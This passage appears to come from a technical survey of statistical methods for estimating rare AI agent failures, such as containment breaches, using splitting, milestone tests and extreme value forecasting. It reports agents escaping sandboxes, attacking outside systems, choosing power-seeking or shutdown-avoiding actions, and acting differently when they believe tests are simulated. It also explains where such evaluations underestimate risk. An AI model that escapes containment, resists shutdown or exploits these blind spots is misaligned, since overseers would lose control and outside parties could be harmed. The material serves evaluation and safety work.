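| Basis for grouping | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Tests with an estimate of zero | Efficiency (naive sampling = 1) |
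|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal activations, then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 1.86 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 | 91.2% | 0.18 |

The toxicity score defines the event, but it was a poor guide early in a story, before anything toxic had appeared. With that score alone, 97% of the final samples were toxic, but the estimate was less precise than naive sampling with the same budget. Producing many failures therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate, since most of them may be near-copies with tiny weights. The model's internal activations helped because they carried information about where the story was heading. However, another choice of activations gave an efficiency of 1.01, which is no real gain, and even the best result was only about twice as efficient as naive sampling.

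Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests. It worked in the three categories they highlight, but failures there were not rare. The rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so 1,024 ordinary responses would contain about 3 to 39 failures.

Another test is more useful for containment because it changed the definition of failure. The researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event nearly seven times as common, and then reused the samples. The weighted ensemble estimates were within about 14% of the direct count. Two methods that alter the sampling process had concentrated on the original event, and their estimates were about 60% too low. A developer who decides after a test to count out-of-scope actions as violations could likewise reuse the runs, if the records show those actions.

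If labelled failures are available, the tester can learn a score from them. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this for a population of users, a small fraction of whom try to make a model give harmful answers. An automated attacker rewrote its requests over up to 20 turns, and a second model judged the replies. The score was the reply's position along the main direction of variation in the judge's internal activations.

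High-scoring replies are not all harmful, and some harmful replies score low. The researchers therefore used splitting to estimate the probability of a high score, then corrected it:

P(harmful) = P(high score) × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that score high. If precision is 80% and recall is 50%, the correction is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.

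The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the test could not confirm that level of accuracy. The correction also depended on the kind of attack. When the researchers applied the old correction to a new style of attack, the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they measured precision and recall again.

The underlying behaviour was also common. Attacks succeeded 5–25% of the time, and the researchers got a small rate for the fleet by multiplying this by the fraction of hostile users, such as 1 in 1,000. A tester could measure a 5% success rate directly and do the same multiplication. The result is therefore weaker evidence for cases where the behaviour itself is rare. A developer whose agent has never broken containment also has no failures from which to measure recall.

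### Saving and restarting an agent

Copying a language model's side of a run is easy because the text so far determines the probabilities of the next token. The tester can give the same text to ten copies and let each continue. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that does something similar to solve maths problems, with many partial solutions in parallel. The system was much more likely to fail when most of the weight fell on a few partial solutions, which is the same problem as shared ancestors in splitting.

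An agent's environment is harder to copy. A transcript may record that the agent started a program, but replaying the transcript does not restore the program's memory. A snapshot of a virtual machine can preserve files, memory and running processes together. If the agent keeps notes or a database elsewhere, the tester has to save those at the same moment, or a restarted agent may find records of events that have not yet happened in its environment.

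The tester can't rewind outside services. If one copy of an agent changes a record on a live website, the other copies will find it changed, so the runs are no longer independent. This happened in AISI's exercise, when later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. Splitting would make this worse because it deliberately runs the most dangerous copies many times, so live services are unsuitable for both statistical and safety reasons.

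A simulated service inside the snapshot avoids the interference, but only if it can respond to requests nobody anticipated. Recorded replies work only while the agent makes the same requests as before, but splitting is useful only when the copies do different things. A restored machine may also have an expired login or a clock that jumps, and the agent might notice. Before relying on restarted runs, a tester could save and restore some ordinary runs, without selecting among them, and compare their later behaviour with that of uninterrupted runs. A difference would mean restarting had changed the process being measured.

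Agents that exchange messages need a joint snapshot. A copy of just one agent from the OpenAI incident would have been exchanging messages with agents at a different point in time. It makes sense to copy the whole group in such cases, although each copy then takes far more computing resources.

### Which way the estimate is wrong

A splitting estimate can be too low because of lost routes or too high because a heavily weighted run happens to fail. These errors have different costs for a developer. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure of accuracy that makes the choice explicit. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the loss is

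∫ from q to p of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate gives 4.8 times the loss of the high one.

They used this measure to test splitting on Wu and Hilton's small models, with target tokens that the models output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They varied the model's internal activations rather than the input text. The score was the target token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, which is negative until the model would output the target. At each level they discarded the activations with the lowest scores, copied the rest and changed the copies at random, rejecting any change that took the score below that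 level.

With α = 1.5, splitting was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with an earlier extrapolation method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the extrapolation method did best because it tended to overestimate. Without rescaling based on known answers, Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

A developer deciding whether to release an agent would probably want α above 1.5, since underestimating a containment risk is usually worse than overestimating it. That could favour the extrapolation method, although it might not also overestimate for a different model. Parulekar and Liu say that their own estimates are not certified bounds either. They had to fit a distribution to the activations, and a poor fit caused some severe underestimates. Some of the activations they sampled may also not correspond to any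 possible text.

Wang and colleagues give a formal guarantee, but it limits only overestimation. Under their assumptions, for any chosen δ, the estimate has at least a 1 − δ chance of being no more than 1/δ times the probability it targets, no matter when the tester stops. With δ at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times too high. An estimate of zero would always satisfy this guarantee, but a release decision needs a limit on how far the true rate could be above the estimate.

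### Long runs

The main advantage of splitting for agents is that its error doesn't automatically grow with the number of actions. The error of importance sampling can, because each run's weight is a product of probability ratios, one for every action. With splitting, six stages with a pass rate of 0.1 each give the same ideal error of 23% whether a run has 100 actions or 10,000. Longer runs still take more compute, and they create more chances to drop a dangerous run because its score is too low.

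Dorman and colleagues avoid that product differently, using a method from statistical physics called *transition path sampling*. They cut a finished text at a random point, let the original model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to its score and a chosen bias. Since the bias depends only on the score of the whole text, the token probabilities cancel when they convert the samples back to the original distribution. Like splitting, the method restarts the model partway through, but it makes one long chain of changes instead of passing a population through levels.

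They tested it on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, using 100-token continuations of one prompt. Among other things, they estimated how often the model produced text that was very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, theirs could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. But doubling the length of the chains changed some of the rarest estimates by nearly 100%, so the researchers consider those probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues found that the method produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the small changes at each step, which make it hard to reach an isolated kind of failure.

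Splitting would also take far more running time for an agent. Dorman and colleagues generated roughly eight million continuations for each property they studied, rewriting about half of the text each time. If an agent's full run lasts 20 hours, eight million half-runs would take about 80 million agent-hours.

So far, the case for splitting on long runs is mathematical. On short texts, Yang and colleagues' importance sampling cut computing time by a factor of hundreds for some very rare events. Liu and colleagues' best result was a factor of about two, though for different events. None of these experiments selected and restarted an agent that was acting in an environment. Anthropic came closest when it replayed its incidents, restarting runs from chosen points and counting the outcomes. Those runs had already gone wrong or nearly had, so the replays estimate the later factors in the product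 but not the probability of getting that far.

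## Milestone tests and campaigns of many attempts

Splitting makes no progress if no run reaches the first level. The *milestone method* avoids this problem by starting the agent partway through the task. The tester divides a dangerous task into ordered steps, called milestones, and for each one prepares the situation an agent would be in after completing the earlier steps. The tester has the agent try each milestone several times from that situation, then multiplies the success rates to estimate its chance of completing the whole task. The developer wants the agent to fail these tests, so a clean record is one in which the agent never succeeded.

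### Forty tests and a product

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues introduced the method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They used it to test whether models could complete tasks an AI system would need to master to spread by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reanalyses one of these tasks, which had four milestones. Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task in a single trial below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% probability.

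Forty failed runs can support such a low figure only because the method multiplies. If a model failed forty runs of the whole task, the zero-failure bound at 97.5% confidence would be 8.8%. Now spread the forty runs evenly over four milestones. If the model passes each milestone with the same probability, the same calculation limits that probability to 8.8%, and the chance of passing all four in a row is at most

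0.088⁴ ≈ 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,600.

Equal probabilities are the worst case, because unequal probabilities that fit the record equally well have a smaller product. Phuong and colleagues' figure is not directly comparable because it is a Bayesian bound with a uniform prior for each milestone.

### A containment failure as a chain

A containment failure can be described as a chain in which the agent:

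1. starts looking for a way past its limits
2. gets through the technical barrier
3. gains access to an outside system
4. takes an action that affects it.

The four milestones fit an agent that deliberately breaks out of a sealed sandbox. In Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, only the last two remained. The network was already open, and an agent that mistook a real company for part of the exercise had no need to look for a way out. Twenty clean tests at those two milestones would support a bound of 2.8%, about 470 times the bound for all four.

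The chain also mixes ability with inclination. Phuong and colleagues measured whether models could achieve goals they were given. A tester can measure milestones 2 to 4 the same way, because an agent that fails when told to try its best is unlikely to do better without being told. But an agent told to look for a way out is certain to pass milestone 1. The tester has to either assume that the agent always passes it or measure how often it does so in ordinary runs without the instruction, where passing may be very rare.

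It may also be impossible to get a clean record from the strongest models, since OpenAI's models have already escaped from a sandbox. The certificate in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* applies only to clean records, meaning those with no success at any milestone in the test.

### What a failed attempt erases

So far the bounds have covered only a single trial. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, published in October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the risk over a campaign of B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on what a failure costs the agent. Under *full reset*, each failure sends it back to the beginning. Under *full retention*, it keeps every milestone it has passed. If there are k milestones and the agent passes each with a small probability p, the chance that it completes the task is roughly

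- B × p^k under full reset
- (B × p)^k / k! under full retention.

Under full reset, the agent has to pass all k milestones in a row. The sequence can start at about B points in the campaign, and each start has a p^k chance of success. Under full retention, the k successes can come at any time. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose k attempts out of B, and the chance that all k attempts in a given choice succeed is about p^k.

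For example, suppose there are two milestones and the agent makes ten attempts. There are nine pairs of consecutive attempts but 45 pairs in all, so retention makes completion about five times as likely. This advantage grows as the campaign gets longer. The next table gives exact values for two milestones that the agent passes 1% of the time.

| Attempts | Chance of completion, full reset | Chance of completion, full retention |
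|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 99.95% |

While the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts doubles it under full reset. Under full retention, doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by 4 if there are two milestones and by 16 if there are four.

Many agents fall between these extremes. If an agent saves its progress only after the second of four milestones, it must pass the first two in a row and then the last two in a row, so its risk is about B²p⁴/2.

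Full reset describes separate runs in freshly built sandboxes with no shared memory reasonably well, but it describes one long run poorly because the agent keeps its files, notes and any access it has gained. Even separate runs may not reset everything if they can share traces, as AISI's did.

Experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that keeping this work matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly within a run. Scores rose by 6 to 17 percentage points from the first submission to the best result, depending on the benchmark. The paper also compared one long run with several shorter, fresh runs at the same total cost. Fresh runs helped most with answering questions and least on tasks with a persistent environment, as one would expect if restarting throws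 away useful work.

### What ten clean tests per milestone support

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then use the 2024 record to ask how long a campaign can be if the chance of completion must stay at or below 1% with 97.5% confidence.

Under full reset, four successes in a row can start at B − 3 points in B attempts, and the chance of success from each starting point is at most 1 in 16,600. The risk therefore stays within 1% for up to 166 starting points, or 169 attempts. This limit is slightly too cautious, because a sequence that fails partway uses up attempts at which another could have started. A computer-assisted proof that allows for this raises the limit to 185 attempts.

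If the agent keeps all its progress after a failure, the limit is 10 attempts. With an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone, it collects four successes in ten attempts 0.8% of the time, and in eleven attempts 1.2% of the time. Within 185 attempts, it would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time. The same forty tests can therefore support a risk of 1% or be consistent with near-certain completion, depending on how much progress a failure erases. A single save point after the second milestone reduces the limit from 169 attempts to 20, by the same method of counting.

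More testing helps much less if the agent keeps its progress. In the next table, the full-reset figures use the simpler count, which gives 169 instead of 185.

| Milestones | Clean tests at each | Attempts supported, full reset | Attempts supported, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

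Quadrupling the number of tests per milestone supports 219 times as many attempts under full reset, but fewer than four times as many under full retention. To show that a campaign of a million attempts at four milestones has a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 1,200 clean tests under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

The last row of the table warrants caution because going from four milestones to six adds only twenty tests but supports 1,300 times as many attempts. If two of the six milestones depend on the same missing skill, they are effectively one milestone, and the number of attempts in that row is far too high.

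If only some milestones save progress, the tester also has to decide where to test. Tests add little in stretches that the agent will almost certainly get through within its budget, because those stretches don't limit the risk. For rare risks and large budgets, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the most efficient plan divides nearly all its tests equally among the milestones in the other stretches.

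The developer also has to count attempts in deployment the same way as in the test. A run as long as those in Anthropic's incidents could exceed a limit of ten attempts many times over. Attempts must also be comparable in effort. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token limit per run from one million to ten million increased scores by an average of 11.7 points. A test that stops each attempt early could therefore underestimate the success rate of an agent that works for longer.

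### One route, with no steps skipped

The certificate assumes that the agent can complete the task only by passing the milestones in order. If some unlisted route succeeds in 1 in 1,000 trials, the true risk is at least 1 in 1,000, no matter how small the product for the listed route is.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this premise on ten tasks that the models could sometimes complete. The models, mostly GPT-4o, had to run code and solve logic and mathematics problems. For each task, the researchers compared the success rate over 100 complete runs with an estimate from 100 runs per milestone.

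The researchers first counted a complete run as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under this rule, the milestone estimates were accurate, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one task. When the researchers instead counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks. The estimates were consistently too low because agents had reached the answer in ways that the milestones did not cover.

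This is the more dangerous direction for a safety test. The bias could also be larger on other tasks, because Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential ones that suited the method. Their example of a less sequential task is debugging a large program, where an agent could sensibly start with any of several faults. Someone assessing containment also cares only about the final outcome, since the harm to an outside system is the same whichever route the agent took.

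Complete runs have the opposite weakness, because they may reveal nothing about the later steps if the agent fails early. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a security task on which Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing something it had obtained earlier. Checkpoints showed that it had mostly failed before reaching that step. Developers should therefore report both milestone tests and complete runs. If an agent succeeds in complete runs more often than the milestone results predict, the list is missing milestones.

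### A cap that holds after every history

The certificate also needs a limit on the agent's chance of success that holds after every possible history, including everything the agent has learned, stored or been told. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a short example to show why a limit on the average isn't enough.

Suppose 1% of campaigns have a hidden condition that makes every attempt succeed, and every attempt fails in the other 99%. An agent that passes the first milestone in a campaign is then certain to pass the second, so its chance of passing both is 1 in 100. It would still be 1 in 100 with ten milestones. A tester who starts a fresh campaign for each test would find that the agent passes each milestone 1% of the time. Multiplying the rates for two milestones would then give an incorrect estimate of 1 in 10,000 for passing both.

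For containment, the hidden condition might be a flaw in the sandbox that makes every later step easy. It could also be the model's belief that its environment is simulated, which could lead it to take every step it would refuse if it thought the systems were real.

A hidden condition also undermines the certificate for four milestones. If it is present in 2% of campaigns and the agent otherwise never succeeds, forty separate tests come out clean with probability 0.98^40, or 45%. The tester would then certify a risk of at most 1% when the true risk is 2%, a mistake that should happen at most 2.5% of the time at 97.5% confidence. If the steps may depend on one another in any way, a 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo implies that forty clean milestone tests support a bound of only about 9% on a single trial, no better than forty clean runs of the whole task.

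Weaker dependence matters as well. If an agent passes two steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes, then

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of two steps, a correlation of 0.1 between them raises its chance of passing both from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured this kind of dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act through text. For both models tested, success at one step was positively correlated with success at others, and multiplying the separate success rates underestimated the agents' chance of getting through more than a few steps. In a second experiment, which used chains of questions, they found a small effect in only one of four conditions. The dependence may therefore be stronger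 when each action builds on the results of earlier ones.

Multiplying the rates is still valid if the second rate is measured on agents that passed the first step themselves, as in splitting. A tester who has never seen an agent pass that step has no such runs to restart from. A state prepared by hand contains the results of the step, but not necessarily the hidden condition that produced them.

An agent can also exceed the limit by learning from its failures. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, repeated submissions on a set of expert-level questions added 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 points when they were told whether each answer was correct. Feedback may also have changed how long the models kept trying, but either way, a limit measured on first attempts would be a poor guide to later ones.

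### The transport assumption

Even a perfect set of milestone tests measures success only from the states the tester prepared. Applying the results to deployment requires the *transport assumption*, which is that the probabilities measured in the test are at least as high as those in deployment. For the milestone method, this means that an agent in deployment never has a better chance of reaching a milestone than it had from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the tests do not check this. A clean test record is equally likely whether or not the agent would do better from the states it reaches in deployment, so running more tests from the same prepared states cannot show whether the assumption holds.

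The starting state can greatly change a model's success rate even when it shouldn't matter. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of mathematics problems in which the second did not depend on the first. Across four DeepSeek models, average success on the second problem was 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing from the first, 57.2% when it included the first answer, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning. The prompts' instructions also differed, so the earlier work may not have caused the improvement. Even so, a tester who prepared the second stage with the barest prompt would have set a limit of 36%, which the models would have exceeded under another reasonable prompt.

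A developer can look for such errors by choosing tasks that the agent sometimes completes and comparing the milestone estimate with the success rate in complete runs, as Højmark and colleagues did. If the estimate is too low on those tasks, the developer has little reason to trust it on a task where the agent has never succeeded. Agreement between the two is some evidence for the method, but only for similar tasks and states. Complete runs in a test environment also can't show whether the agent would behave the same way outside it.

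## Extreme value methods: extrapolating from the worst cases seen

If a test records how close each run came to failing, and not just whether it failed, evaluators may be able to use the closest calls to estimate how likely a failure is before any has happened. Coastal engineers do something similar when they design a breakwater for a wave higher than any in their records. The branch of statistics behind such forecasts is called *extreme value theory*.

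Importance sampling and splitting work by producing many failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Extrapolation can work without any failures, but it assumes that rare cases continue the pattern of common ones.

### The two classical results

Give each run a score that is higher the closer the run comes to failure, and let M be the highest of n scores. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes how M varies from one set of n runs to the next. If the distribution of M, suitably rescaled, settles into any stable shape as n grows, then for large n

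P(M ≤ x) ≈ exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), the *Gumbel distribution*. *forecasting extreme outcomes* compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, which similarly describes the distribution of averages.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers every score above a high threshold u, so it uses more of the data than the maximum alone. Under essentially the same conditions, the amount y by which a score exceeds u approximately follows the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

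P(excess ≤ y) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

When ξ is 0, this becomes 1 − e^(−y/σ). The shape ξ is the same in both theorems, but the scale σ is different. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) uses this second approach to predict events more severe than any on record.

The forecast depends largely on the shape parameter. Suppose 1% of runs score above the threshold, σ is one unit, and a run fails if it scores ten units above the threshold.

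| Shape ξ | Upper tail of the scores | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Stops five units above the threshold | 0 |
| 0 | Falls exponentially | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.2 | Falls as a power of the score | 1 in 24,300 |

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of an estimated shape as about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. In this example, 10,000 runs give 100 such scores. If the true shape is 0, the standard error is 0.1, and about 95% of estimates would fall between −0.2 and 0.2. The same test could therefore lead to any row of the table.

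Both theorems usually assume independent scores from a single distribution. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), they can also allow weakly dependent scores if the distribution stays the same over time. An agent that learns between runs may violate that condition. Both theorems describe limiting behavior, so a tester can't use them to determine how many runs are enough or how high the threshold must be.

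Zhou shows how these problems appear in practice. He had a classifier score the toxicity of text from four open language models, and found three ways to get a misleading shape:

- *Too few scores.* With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. A standard test of fit had raised no objection to the smaller sample.
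- *A score with a ceiling.* The classifier's scores cannot exceed 1, and many toxic texts scored just below it. For one model the estimated shape was 1.21 above the 95th percentile, a very heavy tail, and −1.01 above the 99th, a hard limit. Rescaling the scores to remove the ceiling gave −0.18 above the 99th percentile.
- *A lucky threshold.* After rescaling, one pair of models seemed to differ in shape at one of five thresholds and at none of the others.

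### Choosing a score

These methods can't be fitted to a pass/fail record, because every run scores either 0 or 1. If no run fails, the highest score is 0 whatever the true failure rate. If a few runs fail, they all score 1, so the scores above the threshold don't vary and can't be used to estimate σ or ξ.

The tester needs a score that varies among runs without failures, and it should reach its highest value only when a run fails. A forecast of the highest scores will miss any failures that happen at low scores, and it will overcount failures if runs can reach the highest score without failing.

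*Steps short of the boundary* is the most obvious score for containment. It reaches zero exactly when the agent crosses, provided every route out passes through the listed steps. But with four steps, for example, the score has only five possible values, and neither theorem works well with so many ties. The score may also not change until the agent crosses, which is also a problem for splitting.

*Severity* stays at zero until the agent does something wrong, so it is useful only if testing produced some violations. If severe violations are larger versions of minor ones, a developer could use the minor ones to estimate how bad the worst of a million runs would be. But reading a file outside the working directory may have different causes from attacking another company, in which case it provides little evidence about such attacks.

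The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a response sampled from the model shows the target behaviour. For an agent, the query would be a task and its starting environment. The elicitation probability is 1 only if the task always leads to failure. A task can lead to failure at any value above zero, and the forecast accounts for this because the average elicitation probability over all tasks is the failure rate.

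Elicitation probabilities are hard to measure for an agent. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times, at 20 hours per run, takes two million agent-hours. If no run fails, every estimated probability is zero, and the tester has only a pass/fail record. Importance sampling could estimate smaller probabilities, but it can't yet do so for long runs.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to use the model's token probabilities. At each action, the tester could calculate the probability that the model writes a particular forbidden command next, then treat these probabilities as hazards and combine them into a score for the whole run. This score is above zero even if the agent never writes the command, but it covers only that exact wording of the command. If the agent writes out a plan before it acts, the score may also stay near zero until the plan includes the command and then jump almost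 to 1, which leaves few intermediate values to extrapolate from.

Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much a narrow score can miss. They told a language model to keep a password secret and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply began with the password. In 8,064 sampled replies from one model, the password appeared in 388. In 170 of those (44%), it appeared only after the first token, so the score did not directly measure these leaks.

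### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed the main application of extreme value theory to language models. They start with an elicitation probability p for each test query and convert it to the score

ψ = −log(−log p).

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives a score of −2.2, 1 in 100 gives −1.5, and 1 in 2 gives 0.4. The score grows without limit as p approaches 1, which avoids the crowding that Zhou found with raw probabilities.

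The forecast then assumes that the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail, with a shape of zero. In such a tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = b − aψ.

To make a forecast, the tester:

1. takes the ten highest scores among the m test queries
2. plots the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score, which is about i/m for the i-th highest
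3. fits a straight line by least squares, which gives a and b
4. extends the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds.

Setting the share to 1/n gives a score of (log n + b)/a. Converting back to a probability,

−log(p_max) = e^(−b/a) × n^(−1/a),

where p_max is the forecast elicitation probability of the worst of n deployment queries. The same line gives two other forecasts. One is how often a query's elicitation probability exceeds some level, such as 50%. The other is the *total risk*, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

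1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues estimate this by simulating n queries, taking ordinary elicitation probabilities from the test and extreme ones from the line.

The theorem alone does not justify a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues support it by analogy with training, where a model's error tends to fall as a power of the amount of computation. Picking the worst of more queries is a little like optimising for longer, so they expect −log(p_max) to fall as a power of n. This is a reason to try the straight line, but only data can show whether it holds for a particular behaviour.

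### What the tests found

The first tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. The target behaviour was usually one fixed harmful sentence, and the researchers could calculate its probability without sampling any answers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

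Forecasts for the worst query used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, so the longest extrapolation was 900-fold. The comparison method was a *log-normal* fit, which treats all the scores ψ as normally distributed and extrapolates from their mean and standard deviation, so it depends mostly on ordinary queries.

The second set of tests concerned misaligned actions. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under them. Each question offered one acceptable action and one that sought power, avoided shutdown or copied the model's weights or important information elsewhere. The researchers forecast the probability of the bad choice under the system prompt most likely to produce it.

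The next table converts the average errors, which Jones and colleagues report in powers of ten, into factors.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse, frequency above a set level | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Misuse, total risk from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |
| Misaligned actions, worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, frequency above 50% | 11 | 13,000 |

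The straight-line fit clearly did better than the log-normal fit, especially for frequencies, where a small error in the tail causes a very large error in the rate. It also underestimated the worst misuse query only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

A typical error of 50-fold is still large. The worst-query forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

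The errors for misaligned actions look much smaller partly because the probabilities were often high, and a forecast of 80% can be at most 1.25 times too low. When no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions into a single score, the two methods were about equally accurate. Jones and colleagues also warn that the answer a model chooses on a form may not reflect what it does in an open-ended task.

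In one smaller test, the researchers counted answers that contained a telltale keyword instead of relying on a fixed sentence. They sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries. Fitting the line requires ten scores, so they sampled 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced any harmful answer in 100 attempts. The forecast of the worst query's probability of producing a harmful answer was off by a factor of 1.5 on average, and it correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

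### A small change in slope

The forecast depends heavily on the slope a. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, the worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the deployment will have a million queries. Then −ln(p_max) starts at 9.21, and a thousandfold increase in n multiplies it by 1,000^(−1/a). If a is 4, this factor is 0.178, so

−ln(p_max) = 9.21 × 0.178 = 1.64, and p_max = e^(−1.64) = 0.19.

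If a is 8, the factor is 0.422 and p_max is 0.02. The next table also shows how many failures to expect from the riskiest thousand of the million queries if the model answers each once.

| Slope a | Worst query's probability | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 42% |

Doubling the slope divides the worst query's probability by nine but the expected number of failures by only six. The expected number is less sensitive because it includes many queries that are only slightly less risky than the worst one, and those need less extrapolation. It is also usually the more relevant figure for a release decision.

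Ten scores can't determine the slope precisely. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best estimate of 1/a has a relative error of one third. If the true slope is 6, one standard error either way covers slopes from 4.5 to 9, so estimates of 4 and 8 would both be unremarkable. Using the top 100 scores would reduce the error to about 10%, but the top 100 out of 1,000 includes many ordinary queries, where the line may not be straight.

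The method is also biased upward. Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten scores and a straight tail, the fitted line is too steep on average, which raises the forecast, and the bias grows with the length of the extrapolation. For a thousandfold extrapolation, the forecast score is too high by about 2.8/a. With a slope a of 6, that would turn a true probability of 0.05 into a forecast of 0.16. When Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between models for finding harmful queries, the forecasts also tended to be slightly too high, and more so over longer extrapolations.

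A developer can't rely on an overestimate as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum show how to remove the average error, though not the scatter, by adjusting the share assigned to each of the ten scores.

### A failure mechanism missing from the sample

The forecasts had the opposite bias on real user prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts was 63 times too low for the worst prompt in a set of 2,050.

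The queries may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries for each substance from similar instructions. Real users send much more varied queries, which are more likely to include rare kinds that a small sample misses.

Schwarzer and Niekum separate three sources of error. The first is chance variation in the highest scores, which more scores can reduce. The second is a tail that bends. A generalized Pareto fit can help with this because it estimates the tail's shape parameter instead of assuming it is zero. The third is a rare kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the test. No choice of curve helps with this, because the test scores contain no information about it.

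To see how large the third error can be, return to the developer with 1,000 test queries and a slope of 8. Suppose one query in 100,000 triggers a second failure mechanism, with an elicitation probability of 50%. If a mechanism affects a share ε of queries, the chance that m test queries miss it and n deployment queries include it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n].

With these numbers, that is 99%. The deployment would include about ten such queries, producing five failures on average, compared with a forecast of 0.5 from the riskiest queries. The forecast for the worst query would be 0.02 when the true value is at least 0.5. The second mechanism would not affect the ten highest test scores, the fitted line, or any measure of how well the line fits.

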